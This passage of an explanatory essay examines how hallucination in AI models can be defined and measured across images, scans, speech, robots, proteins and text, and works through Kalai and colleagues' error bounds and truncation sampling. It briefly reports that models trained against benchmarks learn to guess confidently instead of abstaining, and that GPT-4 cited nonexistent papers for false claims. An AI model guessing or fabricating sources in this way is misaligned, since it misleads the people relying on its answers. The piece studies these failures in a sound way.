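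That distinction undermines his slogan, because a picture can be more or less accurate only if there is something for it to be accurate about. Chomet also counts removing shadows and reflections as capturing the moment, since it serves what the user wanted. This may be fair for a family portrait, but in a photograph for an insurance claim, removing a reflection that shows another car could change the verdict.

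### When the picture or the prompt is the reference

When a model describes an existing image, the reference is easy to choose because, as Liu and colleagues put it, the visual evidence defines the truth. They write that researchers first sorted errors by what the description got wrong, such as an object that isn't in the picture or an attribute that doesn't match. A later benchmark, HallusionBench (2024), sorts them by cause. In a "language hallucination", what the model has learned from text overrides what the image shows, and in a "visual illusion", the model misinterprets the image.

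Our six-fingered hand shows how the former could happen. Suppose we show a model the picture and ask how many fingers there are, and it answers "five". That answer fits nearly everything people have written about hands, but it is wrong about this one. A conflict policy, the rule for which source to follow when two contradict each other, has to put the image above general knowledge here.

If a model draws an image from a prompt, we check the image against the prompt. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark for this called *TIFA*, which works much like the claim-by-claim checks on text. A language model turns the prompt into questions with known answers, a second model answers the questions by looking at the picture, and the score is the share of answers that match. Take the prompt "a five-fingered hand holding two red apples":

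| Question | Answer expected from the prompt | Answer from the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a hand? | Yes | Yes |
| How many fingers does it have? | Five | Six |
| How many apples are there? | Two | Two |
| What colour are the apples? | Red | Red |

This picture scores 75%. If the prompt had been only "a hand holding two red apples", there would be no question about fingers, and the same picture would score 100%.

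TIFA has about 4,000 prompts and 25,000 questions. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with people's judgments, compared with 0.33 for an older method that computes one overall similarity between picture and text. Image models from 2023 did well on colour and material but badly on counting and object positions, though image models have improved a great deal since then.

A checker can also become unreliable over time, even if the prompts it checks pictures against stay the same. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) re-examined another benchmark from 2023, which uses an object detector to check pictures against prompts. The benchmark's scores agreed well with human judgments when it came out, but for recent image models they were off by as much as 17.7 percentage points.

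### Scans that the measurements don't determine

The patient's body is the ideal reference for a medical scan, but the scanner doesn't record it directly. In tomography, which includes CT, a machine takes measurements from outside the body and a program uses them to reconstruct an image of the inside. Hospitals would like to take fewer measurements, to spare the patient time or radiation, and use a trained model to fill in the rest.

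A reconstructed image can match the scanner's measurement and still be wrong. Suppose an image has two pixels with true brightness values (5, 5), and the scanner measures only their sum, 10. If a model returns (7, 3), its reconstruction matches the measurement, since 7 + 3 = 10, but both pixels are wrong.

We can say exactly where the error is by writing any image (a, b) as the sum of two parts:

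(a, b) = (m, m) + (d, −d), where m = (a + b)/2 and d = (a − b)/2

The sum of the pixels is 2m, so the measurement tells us that m is 5. It tells us nothing about d, because adding d to one pixel and subtracting it from the other leaves the sum alone. Mathematicians call the set of changes that leave every measurement unaltered the null space. Comparing a few reconstructions with the true values gives this:

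| Reconstruction | Sum | Error in m | Error in d | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (7, 3) | 10 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| (6, 6) | 12 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

A check against the data would accept (7, 3) and reject (6, 6), although (6, 6) is closer to the truth.

The model gets d from its training data. Suppose that of every 100 earlier patients whose pixels summed to 10, 90 had (7, 3) and ten had (5, 5). Then (7, 3) is the most probable answer, and a model that always gives it will be right for 90% of such patients. But our patient has (5, 5), so the model will be wrong. If the developer instead trains the model to minimise the average squared error, its best answer is the average over the 100 patients, (6.8, 3.2), which none of them has. A better program can't prevent these errors, because both kinds of patient produce the same measurement, but a further measurement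 can. If the scanner measures the left pixel separately and gets 5, then (7, 3) is no longer possible.

Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2021), in *On Hallucinations in Tomographic Image Reconstruction*, do the same for full-sized images. They split both the true image and the reconstruction into a part that the measurements determine and a part that they don't, which lies in the null space. They then subtract the true null-space part from the reconstructed one. The resulting hallucination map shows how much false structure the method added, or true structure it missed, at each pixel in the null-space part. In our example the map is (2, −2). Bhadra and colleagues define a separate map for errors in the measured part, since those errors have different causes.

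Computing the map requires the true image, which is available in a simulation but not for a new patient. Researchers can therefore use the map to compare reconstruction methods before hospitals adopt them, but doctors can't use it to check a patient's scan.

*Hallucination Index* (Tivnan, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more recent measure with the same limitation. It compares the whole spread of images that a generative method returns with a reference spread built from the true image. In tests on electron microscope images with simulated noise, cleaner measurements led to a lower index even when the reconstructions looked equally good. A viewer therefore can't use the sharpness of a reconstruction to judge how much of it the model made up.

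### Transcribed speech

The reference for a transcript is the recording. Careful listeners will disagree about some mumbled words, but they will all agree that a sentence transcribed from silence is wrong.

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) examined OpenAI's Whisper, a widely used transcription model, as it stood in 2023. Roughly 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were nowhere in the audio. The researchers judged 38% of these invented passages harmful, for example because they described violence or contained made-up facts about people. Many of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often causes long pauses, and invented passages were more common in recordings with more silence.

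The usual measure of transcription quality can hide such errors. The word error rate is

(substituted words + omitted words + inserted words) / words in the correct transcript

If a model leaves out the word "um" ten times when the correct transcript has 1,000 words, its word error rate is 1%. The rate is also 1% if the model instead inserts a ten-word sentence about a stabbing. Both error counts are correct, so besides naming the recording as the reference, somebody has to decide which departures from it matter.

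Later work has reduced the problem. The correct transcript of a drill or a barking dog is empty, so any word the model produces is an invention, and researchers can count inventions without a human listener. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) used such noises to look for the source of the invented text in a large version of Whisper. Only 3 of the 20 attention heads in its decoder, small components that weigh earlier parts of the text against one another, accounted for over 75% of it. Retraining those three on recordings without speech cut the inventions by more than 80% and raised the word error rate on ordinary speech by less than 0.1 percentage points. The reduction was measured on noise without speech, and pauses within a conversation may be harder.

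### Robot actions

A robot closing its gripper makes no statement that we could check for truth, so the obvious substitute is to check whether it succeeds at its task. If somebody tells the robot to put a cup on a shelf, we can see whether the cup ends up there, unbroken and with nothing else knocked over.

By that test, an action that nobody has demonstrated can be good. A robot may pick up a cup by its rim, when everyone in the training data used the handle, and get it to the shelf sooner. Engineers who train robots by trial and error want some of this experimentation, preferably in a simulator rather than near people, because a robot that only repeats familiar movements can't discover better ones. Even the most familiar movement fails if the cup has moved and the gripper closes on air.

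A factual check can still apply to the moved cup, since the robot's movement makes sense only if the cup is where it reaches. Liu and colleagues treat the state of the environment as the reference for such systems, and note that it changes as the system acts. For example, whether a game-playing agent can see an object may depend on whether it has already picked up a lamp or opened a door, so a fixed answer key won't work. MIRAGE-Bench (2025), a benchmark they discuss, counts an action as a hallucination if it doesn't fit the instructions, the agent's past actions or what the agent can observe.

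But many bad actions involve no mistake about the world. A robot can locate the cup correctly but choose a route that is too slow, or it can accurately pursue a badly chosen reward. Liu and colleagues want to distinguish these planning and reward errors from hallucination. Lambert suspects that people who work on control seldom talk about hallucination because they already have more specific questions to ask about a failure, such as whether the system misjudged the value of an action or mispredicted its outcome. He therefore thinks hallucinations in physical settings may be easier to analyse than those in language.

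### Proteins that nobody had made

Biologists have used "hallucination" as the name of a method for designing proteins, which are chains of amino acids that fold into shapes. In *De novo protein design by deep network hallucination*, Anishchenko, Pellock and colleagues (2021) wanted chains unlike any in nature that would still fold. They started with random sequences and used a neural network to predict the distances between parts of each folded chain. At first the predictions were nearly featureless, as expected for chains with no particular shape. The researchers then repeatedly changed each sequence, favouring changes that made the predicted distances stand out more sharply from those of an average protein, until the network predicted a definite fold.

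The team couldn't check these predictions against a database because nobody had ever made the proteins, so they made 129 of them in bacteria. Of these, 27 formed a single uniform species in solution and gave optical measurements consistent with the predicted structures. The team worked out the detailed structures of three, which closely matched the predictions.

The proteins were meant to be unlike the training data, and laboratory experiments provided the check. The new theorem among our six outputs is similar, with a proof in place of the experiment. The other 102 proteins show that the network's confidence was not enough by itself, though a one-in-five success rate is very useful when the alternative is to try sequences at random.

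### Images with no reference

Most people who use an image generator aren't reconstructing anything. If the whole prompt is "surprise me", there is no scene or measurement to check the image against and almost no instruction it could violate. A reader of Interconnects commented that for artistic images we generally leave the testing to the user, who decides whether the picture is what they wanted. That works well enough for one user and one picture, but the user is judging by preference, and another user may prefer a hand with six fingers.

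In *RODS*, Tian, Jin and colleagues (2025) propose a general test for diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise from random static step by step. They say that hallucination in these models has no formal definition, and describe it loosely as output without a basis in the underlying data. Their method detects steps at which a slight change to the unfinished image would sharply alter the direction the model takes next, and adjusts those steps. On collections of animal faces, human faces and hands, they report detecting over 70% of the hallucinated images and correcting more than 25%.

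Someone has to decide which images are hallucinated before such percentages can be calculated. Viewers can judge the six-fingered hand only by comparing it with hands they have seen, nearly all of which had five fingers, and that comparison is evidence about how common six-fingered hands are.

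## Why false and improbable are different properties

A six-fingered hand is rare, and most viewers take its rarity as a sign that something has gone wrong. For statements we can test that inference, because we can often find out separately how common a claim is and whether it is true. If false claims were always improbable and true ones always probable, two of the four cells in this table would be empty:

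| | Probable | Improbable |
|---|---|---|
| True | Obama took office in 2009 | A newly proved theorem |
| False | People use only ten per cent of their brains | Friedrich Nietzsche met James Watt |

"Probable" here means probable under the data distribution, p, and it describes a claim however it is phrased. Most writers who mention when Obama took office give the year as 2009. Nietzsche was born 25 years after Watt died, so hardly anybody has written that they met.

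### Common falsehoods

A model that learns p well also learns the mistakes that are common in it. More training on the same text won't fix this, because pretraining rewards the model for reproducing them. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans built a benchmark around this problem in their 2022 paper, "TruthfulQA: Measuring How Models Mimic Human Falsehoods".

TruthfulQA now matters mainly because it made the problem well known. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training makes a chat model less likely than its pretrained base to repeat common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Their 2025 review of ten popular benchmarks doesn't include TruthfulQA, and Bang and colleagues doubted many of its labels.

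*HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) paired each of 817 questions from TruthfulQA with a wrong answer and asked models for scholarly references to support it. The task also included false claims from other collections, and the right response was to decline. GPT-4 supplied references about half the time, and on average a third of the titles in its replies weren't in Semantic Scholar, a large index of research papers. Such a reply can cite a nonexistent paper in support of a false claim that many people have written.

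### Looking for errors in the training data

The main purpose of HALoGEN is to measure how often models make false or unsupported claims. It has 10,923 prompts on nine tasks, and Ravichander and colleagues used it to collect about 150,000 answers from 14 models, the newest of them from 2024. They then searched large collections of web text for the origin of some of the errors, which they sort into three types:

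- Type A: the training data contained the correct fact, but the model still got it wrong
- Type B: the training data contained the incorrect claim, or something that was correct in its context and wrong outside it
- Type C: the training data contained neither the correct fact nor the incorrect claim

An error can belong to both type A and type B. For example, a corpus may contain both news reports that place Obama's birth in Hawaii and conspiracy websites that place it in Kenya.

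The clearest Type B errors came from programming. A Python program usually begins by importing packages, which are pieces of code that other people have published, and models sometimes import packages that aren't in the official index. Many of these names turned out to be in the web text:

| Model | Unlisted packages found in the text | Text searched |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 28 of 73 (38%) | Dolma, OLMo's disclosed training data |
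| GPT-4 | 13 of 25 (52%) | OpenWebText, as a stand-in |
| Llama 3 70B | 21 of 29 (72%) | C4, as a stand-in |

The counts are small, and of the eight models compared, only OLMo had publicly documented training data. The percentages for the other seven therefore show that the names were in circulation, not that the models learned them from those pages.

Ravichander and colleagues read some of the matching documents and found that many of the names were valid in context. Some were files in a programmer's own project, some were parts of a larger package, and some were packages that had since fallen out of use. Others were listed in the index under a different name. For example, one flagged name, "rest_framework", belongs to a popular package that programmers install as "djangorestframework" but import as "rest_framework". A program that imports "rest_framework" will run once the package is installed,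 so for a programmer's purposes the claim that the package doesn't exist is false. The index was the wrong reference for checking import lines because a package's import name can differ from its name in the index.

Other tasks produced errors with less support in the data. In one, models had to say whether any senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college. Ravichander and colleagues examined 500 cases in which a model gave a senator the wrong college, and for the Llama models, C4 commonly contained the correct one. In another task, they asked models about famous meetings between people whose lives never overlapped, such as Nietzsche and Watt. They sampled 100 invented meetings from each of three models and found that the two names rarely occurred in the same document.

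The invented meetings belong in the false and improbable cell of our table only if we measure probability by p. OLMo accepted the premise in 66% of these prompts, so a description of the meeting was a likely response under its own distribution, p̂. GPT-4 declined almost every time. An output can therefore be far from anything in the data but likely under the model that produced it, and a detector that uses that model's probabilities could miss it.

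We should also be careful about inferring probabilities from the three types, because an error is Type B whether one document contains it or a million do. Ravichander and colleagues searched for claims as the models stated them, so they would miss a claim that several documents imply together. They don't say their matches prove what caused an error. Proving that would require training a model with and without the relevant documents.

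### New theorems

A language model can output a correct theorem that nobody had written before. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Quartz (2026) reports that each problem had been open for at least ten years, and that OpenAI published all ten proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. None of the proofs contains "sorry", which Lean users write in place of a step they haven't proved. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model generated the arguments, and staff helped to prepare the manuscripts and translate the proofs into Lean.

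People had asked these questions for years without anybody writing down the answers. If p describes what mathematicians write, this is good evidence that p gives the answers very little probability. It is weaker evidence about p̂, because a proof may be very unlikely when the model starts on a problem and close to certain after hours of reasoning that lead up to it.

OpenAI's much larger release of 6 October 2026 provides weaker evidence. It contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, from an evaluation that posed about 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative as saying that about half the results were released without full verification. The unproved claims could be true, but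 we can't yet use them as examples of true and improbable outputs.

Some of them were false, or at least unproved. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It revised 14 more. A sign error can be a single plus that should be a minus, so a failed proof and a sound one may differ by one character in many pages. The two could have almost the same probability, and finding out which is sound requires following the argument or checking it with a program.

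Several of the most striking claims in OpenAI's AI-written math papers still lack independent confirmation. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a result that rules out zeros of the Riemann zeta function in a certain region and a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. The advisory group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings.

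Even with a complete Lean proof, people still have to check that the formal statement means what the paper claims and that nobody proved it earlier. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the solutions were already in the literature. The mathematician who lists the problems on his website had marked them "open" because he didn't know of a solution. The answers were true but not new, and they may well have been in the training data.

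### A probability test for validity

Falsehood and improbability are different properties, but Kalai and colleagues proved a connection between them. Roughly, if a pretrained model's probabilities don't separate valid strings from errors, the model must generate errors. Nature published a revised version of their paper in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, which keeps the proof for the birthday case below.

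They take a finite set of plausible strings and divide it into the valid ones, V, and the errors, E. The model's error rate is the total probability that it gives to the errors:

err = p̂(E)

They then define a yes-or-no task called Is-It-Valid. Half of its examples are valid strings drawn from p. The other half are errors, drawn so that every string in E is equally likely. A classifier has to tell the two halves apart, and we can turn any language model into such a classifier with one rule:

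accept the string x if p̂(x) > 1/|E|, and reject it otherwise

The symbol |E| stands for the number of errors, so 1/|E| is the probability each error would get if the model spread all its probability evenly over E. This is a cut-off on probability of just the kind that the reader of Interconnects had in mind, applied to whole strings. If we write err_iiv for the share of examples it gets wrong, the theorem is

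err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is the number of valid strings per error, which is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration. If A is the set of strings that the rule accepts, then

δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|

It is the difference between how often the model produces strings that the rule accepts and how often such strings occur in the data. With prompts, the rule uses each response's probability given its prompt, and the ratio becomes the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of erroneous responses to any prompt.

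### Why the bound holds

The rule can go wrong by accepting an error or by rejecting a valid string. It accepts an error only if the model gives that string a probability above 1/|E|, while the string's probability in the task is only 1/(2|E|). Accepted errors therefore add at least twice as much to err as they do to err_iiv.

Let B be the set of all rejected strings. The theorem assumes that p assigns no probability to errors, so all of p(B) lies on valid strings, and rejecting them adds p(B)/2 to err_iiv. Since every string is in either A or B, δ is also the gap between p̂(B) and p(B), so the model assigns B a probability of at least p(B) − δ.

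The valid strings in B account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, because there are at most |V| of them and the model gives each one at most 1/|E|. If it gave a string more, the rule would have accepted it. The rest of the probability, at least p(B) − δ − |V|/|E|, must fall on errors. Adding this to the probability of the accepted errors gives the bound.

A single birthday makes the terms concrete. Suppose that the data always give the correct date for a certain person, but that none of those documents reached the training sample. There are two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 errors, so |V|/|E| is about 0.5%. Here are three ways a model might respond:

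| Model's answer | 2 × err_iiv | δ | Lower bound on err | Actual err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the 365 dates, with equal probability | 100% | 0% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| The same wrong date every time | 100.3% | 100% | None | 100% |
| "I don't know" every time | 100% | 100% | None | 0% |

For the model that guesses evenly, the bound is almost exact. For the other two, subtracting δ makes the bound negative, which is uninformative because an error rate can't be negative. Both have the same δ, even though one is always wrong and the other never is. So when δ is large, the bound no longer guarantees errors, and we can't tell from δ whether the model makes any.

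The bound also implies that if a model never errs, its err_iiv is at most (|V|/|E| + δ)/2. If such a model is also well calibrated, and errors far outnumber valid strings, its probabilities must separate the two almost perfectly. In that special case, the false strings would be nearly the same as the improbable ones.

The formula is no use for true-or-false questions, where |E| = 1 and the ratio |V|/|E| is at least 1. For questions with exactly one right answer and no option to abstain, Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound, which they illustrate with an old kind of model that predicts each word from the previous two. After "was completely out of", such a model can't use the earlier words "She lost it" or "He lost it", so it chooses between "her mind" and "his mind" in the same way for both. If the two beginnings are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time. The right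 answer is easy to learn, so these errors occur because the model is too simple for the task.

### Birthdays that appear once

Birthdays are difficult for language models because they lack information. Kalai and colleagues model birthdays as arbitrary facts, where each correct answer is random and no other fact helps to predict it. Einstein's birthday appears in many documents, and models seldom get it wrong. Another person's may appear only in an obituary, and most people's never appear at all.

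"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate how often a model will be asked about an unfamiliar person. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of prompts that appear exactly once in the training data with an answer, divided by the number of training examples. If 20% of the examples are about people who came up only once, the data must have just missed many other people, and about 20% of future examples will answer a question that the training data didn't. The singleton rate therefore estimates the missing mass, which is the total probability of everything the training data left out.

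The proof connects this to Is-It-Valid with a neat trick. An answer that never appeared can't have influenced the training, so we can imagine somebody choosing the unseen birthdays at random after the training is over. Whatever dates the rule accepts for such a person, its expected error on the task is one half, which means that 2 × err_iiv is at least about as large as the missing mass. Allowing for bad luck in the sample, they show that for any training algorithm, with a probability of at least 99%,

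err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt, which for birthdays is 364. They also describe an algorithm with δ = 0 that comes close to this limit. It memorises every answer it has seen, abstains as often as the data do, and otherwise guesses evenly. With a singleton rate of 20%, the two results give:

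| Training examples | Least possible error rate if δ = 0 | Error rate that the algorithm is guaranteed not to exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | No guarantee | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |

For a million examples, the calculation is 20% − 0.5% − 11.8% = 7.7%. The gap between the columns closes as N grows, because nearly all of it comes from the allowance for bad luck. When N is very large and δ is zero, the bound reduces to the often-quoted version: if a fifth of the facts appear once, the model makes errors on at least a fifth of the facts.

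The result also assumes that there is one way to write each fact and that users ask about the same people the training data covers. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where those assumptions fail. Birthdays suit the theory unusually well because they are harder to guess than many other facts. A person's nationality or profession gives almost no information about the date.

If a birthday did not appear in the training data, the correct date and each wrong date are equally probable under p̂. No probability cut-off can accept the correct date and reject the others, so a probability test cannot distinguish the invented birthday among our test outputs from the real one. The full distribution over dates is more informative than any single probability, because it shows that the model has no information about which date is correct.

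### Calibration before and after post-training

All of this leaves δ, and Kalai and colleagues have a simple argument that pretraining keeps it small. Suppose we multiply the probability of every accepted string by a number s and rescale so that everything adds up to 1 again. The cross-entropy loss, which pretraining minimises, then changes at the rate

p̂(A) − p(A) at s = 1

The size of this rate is exactly δ. If δ isn't zero, changing s slightly in one direction lowers the loss, so training hasn't reached a minimum. The argument holds only if the model can make that adjustment, at least approximately, which seems a safe assumption for a large network.

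A small δ is a modest requirement, since a model that gives every plausible string the same probability has δ = 0 without having learned anything about the language. Anybody with access to training text and the model's probabilities could estimate δ by comparing the shares of training and generated samples that pass the 1/|E| threshold, but they would first need to estimate |E|. That is easy for birthdays, but I doubt anybody could do it for essays.

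The paper's most direct evidence from real models is the pair of GPT-4 plots described earlier, in which calibration worsened after reinforcement learning. The plots support the argument only indirectly, because they show a different kind of calibration from δ, which depends on a single, usually tiny, threshold.

If post-training raises δ, the guarantee weakens by the same amount. With a hundred million examples and a singleton rate of 20%, a δ of 18% would remove it. The theorem explains why a pretrained model makes mistakes about obscure birthdays, but it gives no minimum error rate for a chat model built from that model. Kalai and colleagues attribute the chat model's errors to how benchmarks are scored. Most give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so developers who train for high scores teach their models to guess.

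### Training data without errors

The bound depends on the idealised p introduced earlier, for which p(E) = 0, so every error is out of distribution. Even then, an out-of-distribution string isn't necessarily an error. The theorem requires p to put all its probability on valid strings, but it allows some valid strings to have zero probability. For example, a new mathematical result can be in V even if its probability under p is zero.

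Real corpora contain errors, such as popular misconceptions, so false statements can also be in the support of p. Kalai and colleagues expect real data to make the problem worse, but they do not formally analyze the effect of false training text ("garbage in, garbage out").

We can fill in part of it by repeating the proof. Suppose that p puts a share η of its probability on errors, and that the Is-It-Valid task draws its valid examples from the rest. The same steps then lead to

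err ≥ 2 × (1 − η) × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

With η = 5%, the first term shrinks by a twentieth, so the guarantee barely changes. In the best case, where a model copies p perfectly, the error rate would rise from zero with clean data to 5%, and p alone would not be enough to identify which outputs were wrong.

The assumption that the training data are entirely correct matters more for what Kalai and colleagues say about definitions. Some researchers define hallucinations as outputs with no basis in the training data, much as Bang and colleagues do. Kalai and colleagues point out that their lower bound covers this definition too, because a false statement can't have a basis in entirely correct data. Every error is then an ungrounded output, so ungrounded outputs must be at least as frequent as errors.

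That reasoning is sound, but only in one direction and only for clean data. An ungrounded output can be true, as a new theorem is. With real data, a misconception is an error with plenty of basis in the corpus, so it meets only one of the two definitions, even though they share a lower bound.

Kalai and colleagues first state their theory for plausible strings only, which excludes gibberish. They note that the bound still holds if we add a set of nonsensical strings and count them as errors. "vosk 7 the the elmu quarp" would then count as an error without having to be false.

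### Models that don't answer

Kalai and colleagues argue in their summary for OpenAI that results like these don't make hallucination inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Their paper describes an error-free system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

A system that avoids errors by answering "I don't know" escapes the theorem because it is badly calibrated in the sense of δ. A calibrated model has to abstain about as often as the writers in its training data. Writers seldom publish that they don't know somebody's birthday, so a model that imitates them will usually supply a date. To avoid errors, it has to say "I don't know" far more often than people write it. Those answers are true and useful but improbable under p, so judging outputs only by how well they match the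 data would penalise them.

Wagner and Abend argue that a chat model has no need to be calibrated in this way. If they are right, a theorem that starts from calibrated estimation applies only to an earlier stage of the model's training. That would limit what people can infer from the bound, but it wouldn't affect the proof. Kalai and colleagues themselves present the result as one about pretrained models.

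Kalai and colleagues list other limits of their framework. It treats an answer as an error however many false claims it contains, so a biography with one wrong date counts as badly as a fictitious one. It also assumes that the prompt and the response are enough to determine whether the response is valid. If somebody asks about phones and means landlines, an accurate answer about mobile phones is a mistake, but neither the prompt nor the response shows what the person meant.

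## Probability cut-offs on single tokens

The rule in Kalai and colleagues' proof accepts or rejects a whole string according to its probability. Most software that runs language models applies a similar rule at every step, called truncation, which discards unlikely tokens before the next one is drawn. Truncation sets a boundary of the kind Lambert asked about, since a discarded token can't appear at that point in the output.

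### Rules for discarding tokens

Let p̂(x) be the probability that the model gives to token x at the current step. A truncation method chooses a set A of allowed tokens, sets the probability of every other token to zero, and rescales the rest:

p̂_trunc(x) = p̂(x) / (sum of p̂ over all tokens in A), if x is in A, and 0 otherwise

Four common methods differ only in how they choose A:

- Top-k: A contains the k tokens with the highest p̂.
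- Top-p, or nucleus sampling: A is the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least c. (The "p" in the name is this share of probability. We call it c because p already stands for the data distribution.)
- ε-sampling: A = {x : p̂(x) > ε}, so ε is a fixed floor.
- Min-p: A = {x : p̂(x) ≥ b × p̂_max}, where p̂_max is the probability of the most likely token.

*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced min-p and recommends setting b between 0.05 and 0.1. The min-p floor is high when one token has nearly all the probability and low when the probability is spread over many tokens.

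Suppose somebody asks a model when Obama was inaugurated, and each year is one token. The model gives 2009 a probability of 0.62, 2008 a probability of 0.21 and 2013 a probability of 0.08. The remaining 0.09 is spread evenly over a thousand other tokens. Both 2009 and 2013 are right, because Obama took office for a second term in January 2013.

| Rule | Years kept | Chance of answering "2008" |
|---|---|---|
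| No truncation | All | 21.0% |
| Top-k with k = 1 | 2009 | 0% |
| Top-p with c = 0.8 | 2009, 2008 | 25.3% |
| ε-sampling with ε = 0.05 | 2009, 2008, 2013 | 23.1% |
| Min-p with b = 0.1 | 2009, 2008, 2013 | 23.1% |

Top-p sampling at 0.8 keeps the false year, 2008, and drops a true one, because 0.62 + 0.21 exceeds 0.8. It also makes 2008 more likely, because the remaining tokens share the probability of the discarded ones.

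All four rules keep tokens in order of probability, so no setting can admit 2013 without also admitting 2008. Any setting that excludes 2008 allows only 2009. Unlike these rules, locally typical sampling doesn't follow the order of probability and can discard the most likely token.

Cut-offs on single tokens catch gibberish much better than a cut-off on whole answers does. To produce "vosk 7 the the elmu quarp", a model has to draw one very improbable token after another, and any reasonable minimum probability would rule out the first. But neither kind of cut-off can single out an invented birthday.

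### Truncation as removal of smoothing

Why should a model give any noticeable probability to tokens that don't belong? *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* traces this to the cross-entropy loss, in which the penalty for each token, −log p̂, grows without limit as p̂ approaches zero. A model therefore pays a heavy price if it rules out a token that then turns up, and only a small one if it spreads a little probability over tokens that never do. So it hedges. Hewitt, Manning and Liang describe the result as a mixture:

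p̂ = λp + (1 − λ)u

Here u is a nearly uniform smoothing distribution over the vocabulary, and λ is close to 1. Sampling from p̂ therefore means drawing from the true distribution p most of the time and otherwise picking a token almost uniformly at random. On this view, truncation is meant to undo the smoothing by estimating which tokens have nonzero probability under p.

Even light smoothing can ruin a long text. If smoothing puts 1% of the probability at each step on tokens that don't belong, a 100-token passage has a 63% chance of containing at least one. Hewitt, Manning and Liang give an example using a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four. When they smooth it with a uniform distribution, its text turns to nonsense as soon as it draws a word from outside its original support. The model has no record of what follows the new sequence of words, so it can draw only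 from the smoothing distribution.

Under the mixture, a token with p(x) = 0 has a probability of at most (1 − λ) times the largest value of u. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, λ = 0.8, and a u that never exceeds 1.5 times the even share, the limit is 0.2 × 1.5 / 50,000, or six in a million. A floor at that level would remove every impossible token. In practice, people set floors much higher. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* uses 0.0003 or 0.0009, depending on the model's size, which is at least 50 times as high. Real smoothing is probably far from uniform, and some tokens that don't belong get much more than their even share.

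Hewitt, Manning and Liang use the mixture to criticise the older rules. After the word "Donald", a version of GPT-2 gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so top-p at 0.95 allows no other Donald. A fixed floor has the opposite weakness. After "The", thousands of words are plausible and each has a low probability, so the floor removes many good ones. Their own method, η-sampling, lowers the floor when the model is uncertain:

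η = min(ε, α × exp(−H))

H is the entropy of the next-token distribution (the average of −log p̂(x) over tokens drawn from it), and α is a constant. In a comparison of long documents, people preferred η-sampling in 53% of judgments and top-p in 40%.

Top-p did better on one of their tests, in which a prompt lists several countries with their capitals but leaves the last capital blank. Top-p allowed only the correct capital, while ε-sampling and η-sampling allowed other continuations too. Since the support of p includes people's mistakes, a method that recovered it perfectly would presumably keep 2008 as well as 2009 and 2013.

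*Foundations of Top-k Decoding For Language Models* (2025) starts from a similar intuition, that the true distribution has few possible next tokens and the model adds noise to it. It treats decoding as recovering a sparse distribution. It derives top-k as the special case where closeness to p̂ is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how much two distributions differ.

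### When a threshold guarantees that a token is possible

Finlayson and colleagues prove that a threshold can work without assuming that the smoothing is uniform. They assume instead that the model never underestimates the log-probability of any token by more than some amount γ:

log p(x) − log p̂(x) ≤ γ for every token x

This is the same as requiring p̂(x) ≥ p(x) × exp(−γ). The theorem is that every token with

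p̂(x) > 1 − exp(−γ)

has a true probability above zero.

The proof uses the fact that probabilities add up to 1. If the model gives x too much probability, it must give other tokens too little by the same total amount. By assumption, each token's shortfall is at most a fraction 1 − exp(−γ) of its true probability. The true probabilities of the other tokens add up to at most 1, so the excess p̂(x) − p(x) is at most 1 − exp(−γ). If p(x) = 0, the excess is all of p̂(x), so p̂(x) can't exceed the threshold.

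Suppose we knew that our model gives every year at least 90% of its true probability. The threshold is then 10%. Both 2009 and 2008 exceed it, so both must be in the support of p. The year 2013 falls below it, so we can't tell from this test whether anyone would write it. The guarantee holds, but the accepted set still contains the false year and lacks a true one.

At the settings people use, the assumption is very demanding. With a floor of 0.0009, the guarantee holds only if the model gives every token at least 99.91% of its true probability, which seems very unlikely for a vocabulary of 50,000. Finlayson and colleagues also show, without needing to know p, that γ is at most −log of the smallest probability the model assigns. But putting that limit into the theorem gives a threshold of 1 minus the smallest probability. No token can exceed this threshold, because its probability and the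 smallest one would add up to more than 1. So the theorem helps to explain why thresholds work, but we can't use it to choose one without knowing how wrong the model is.

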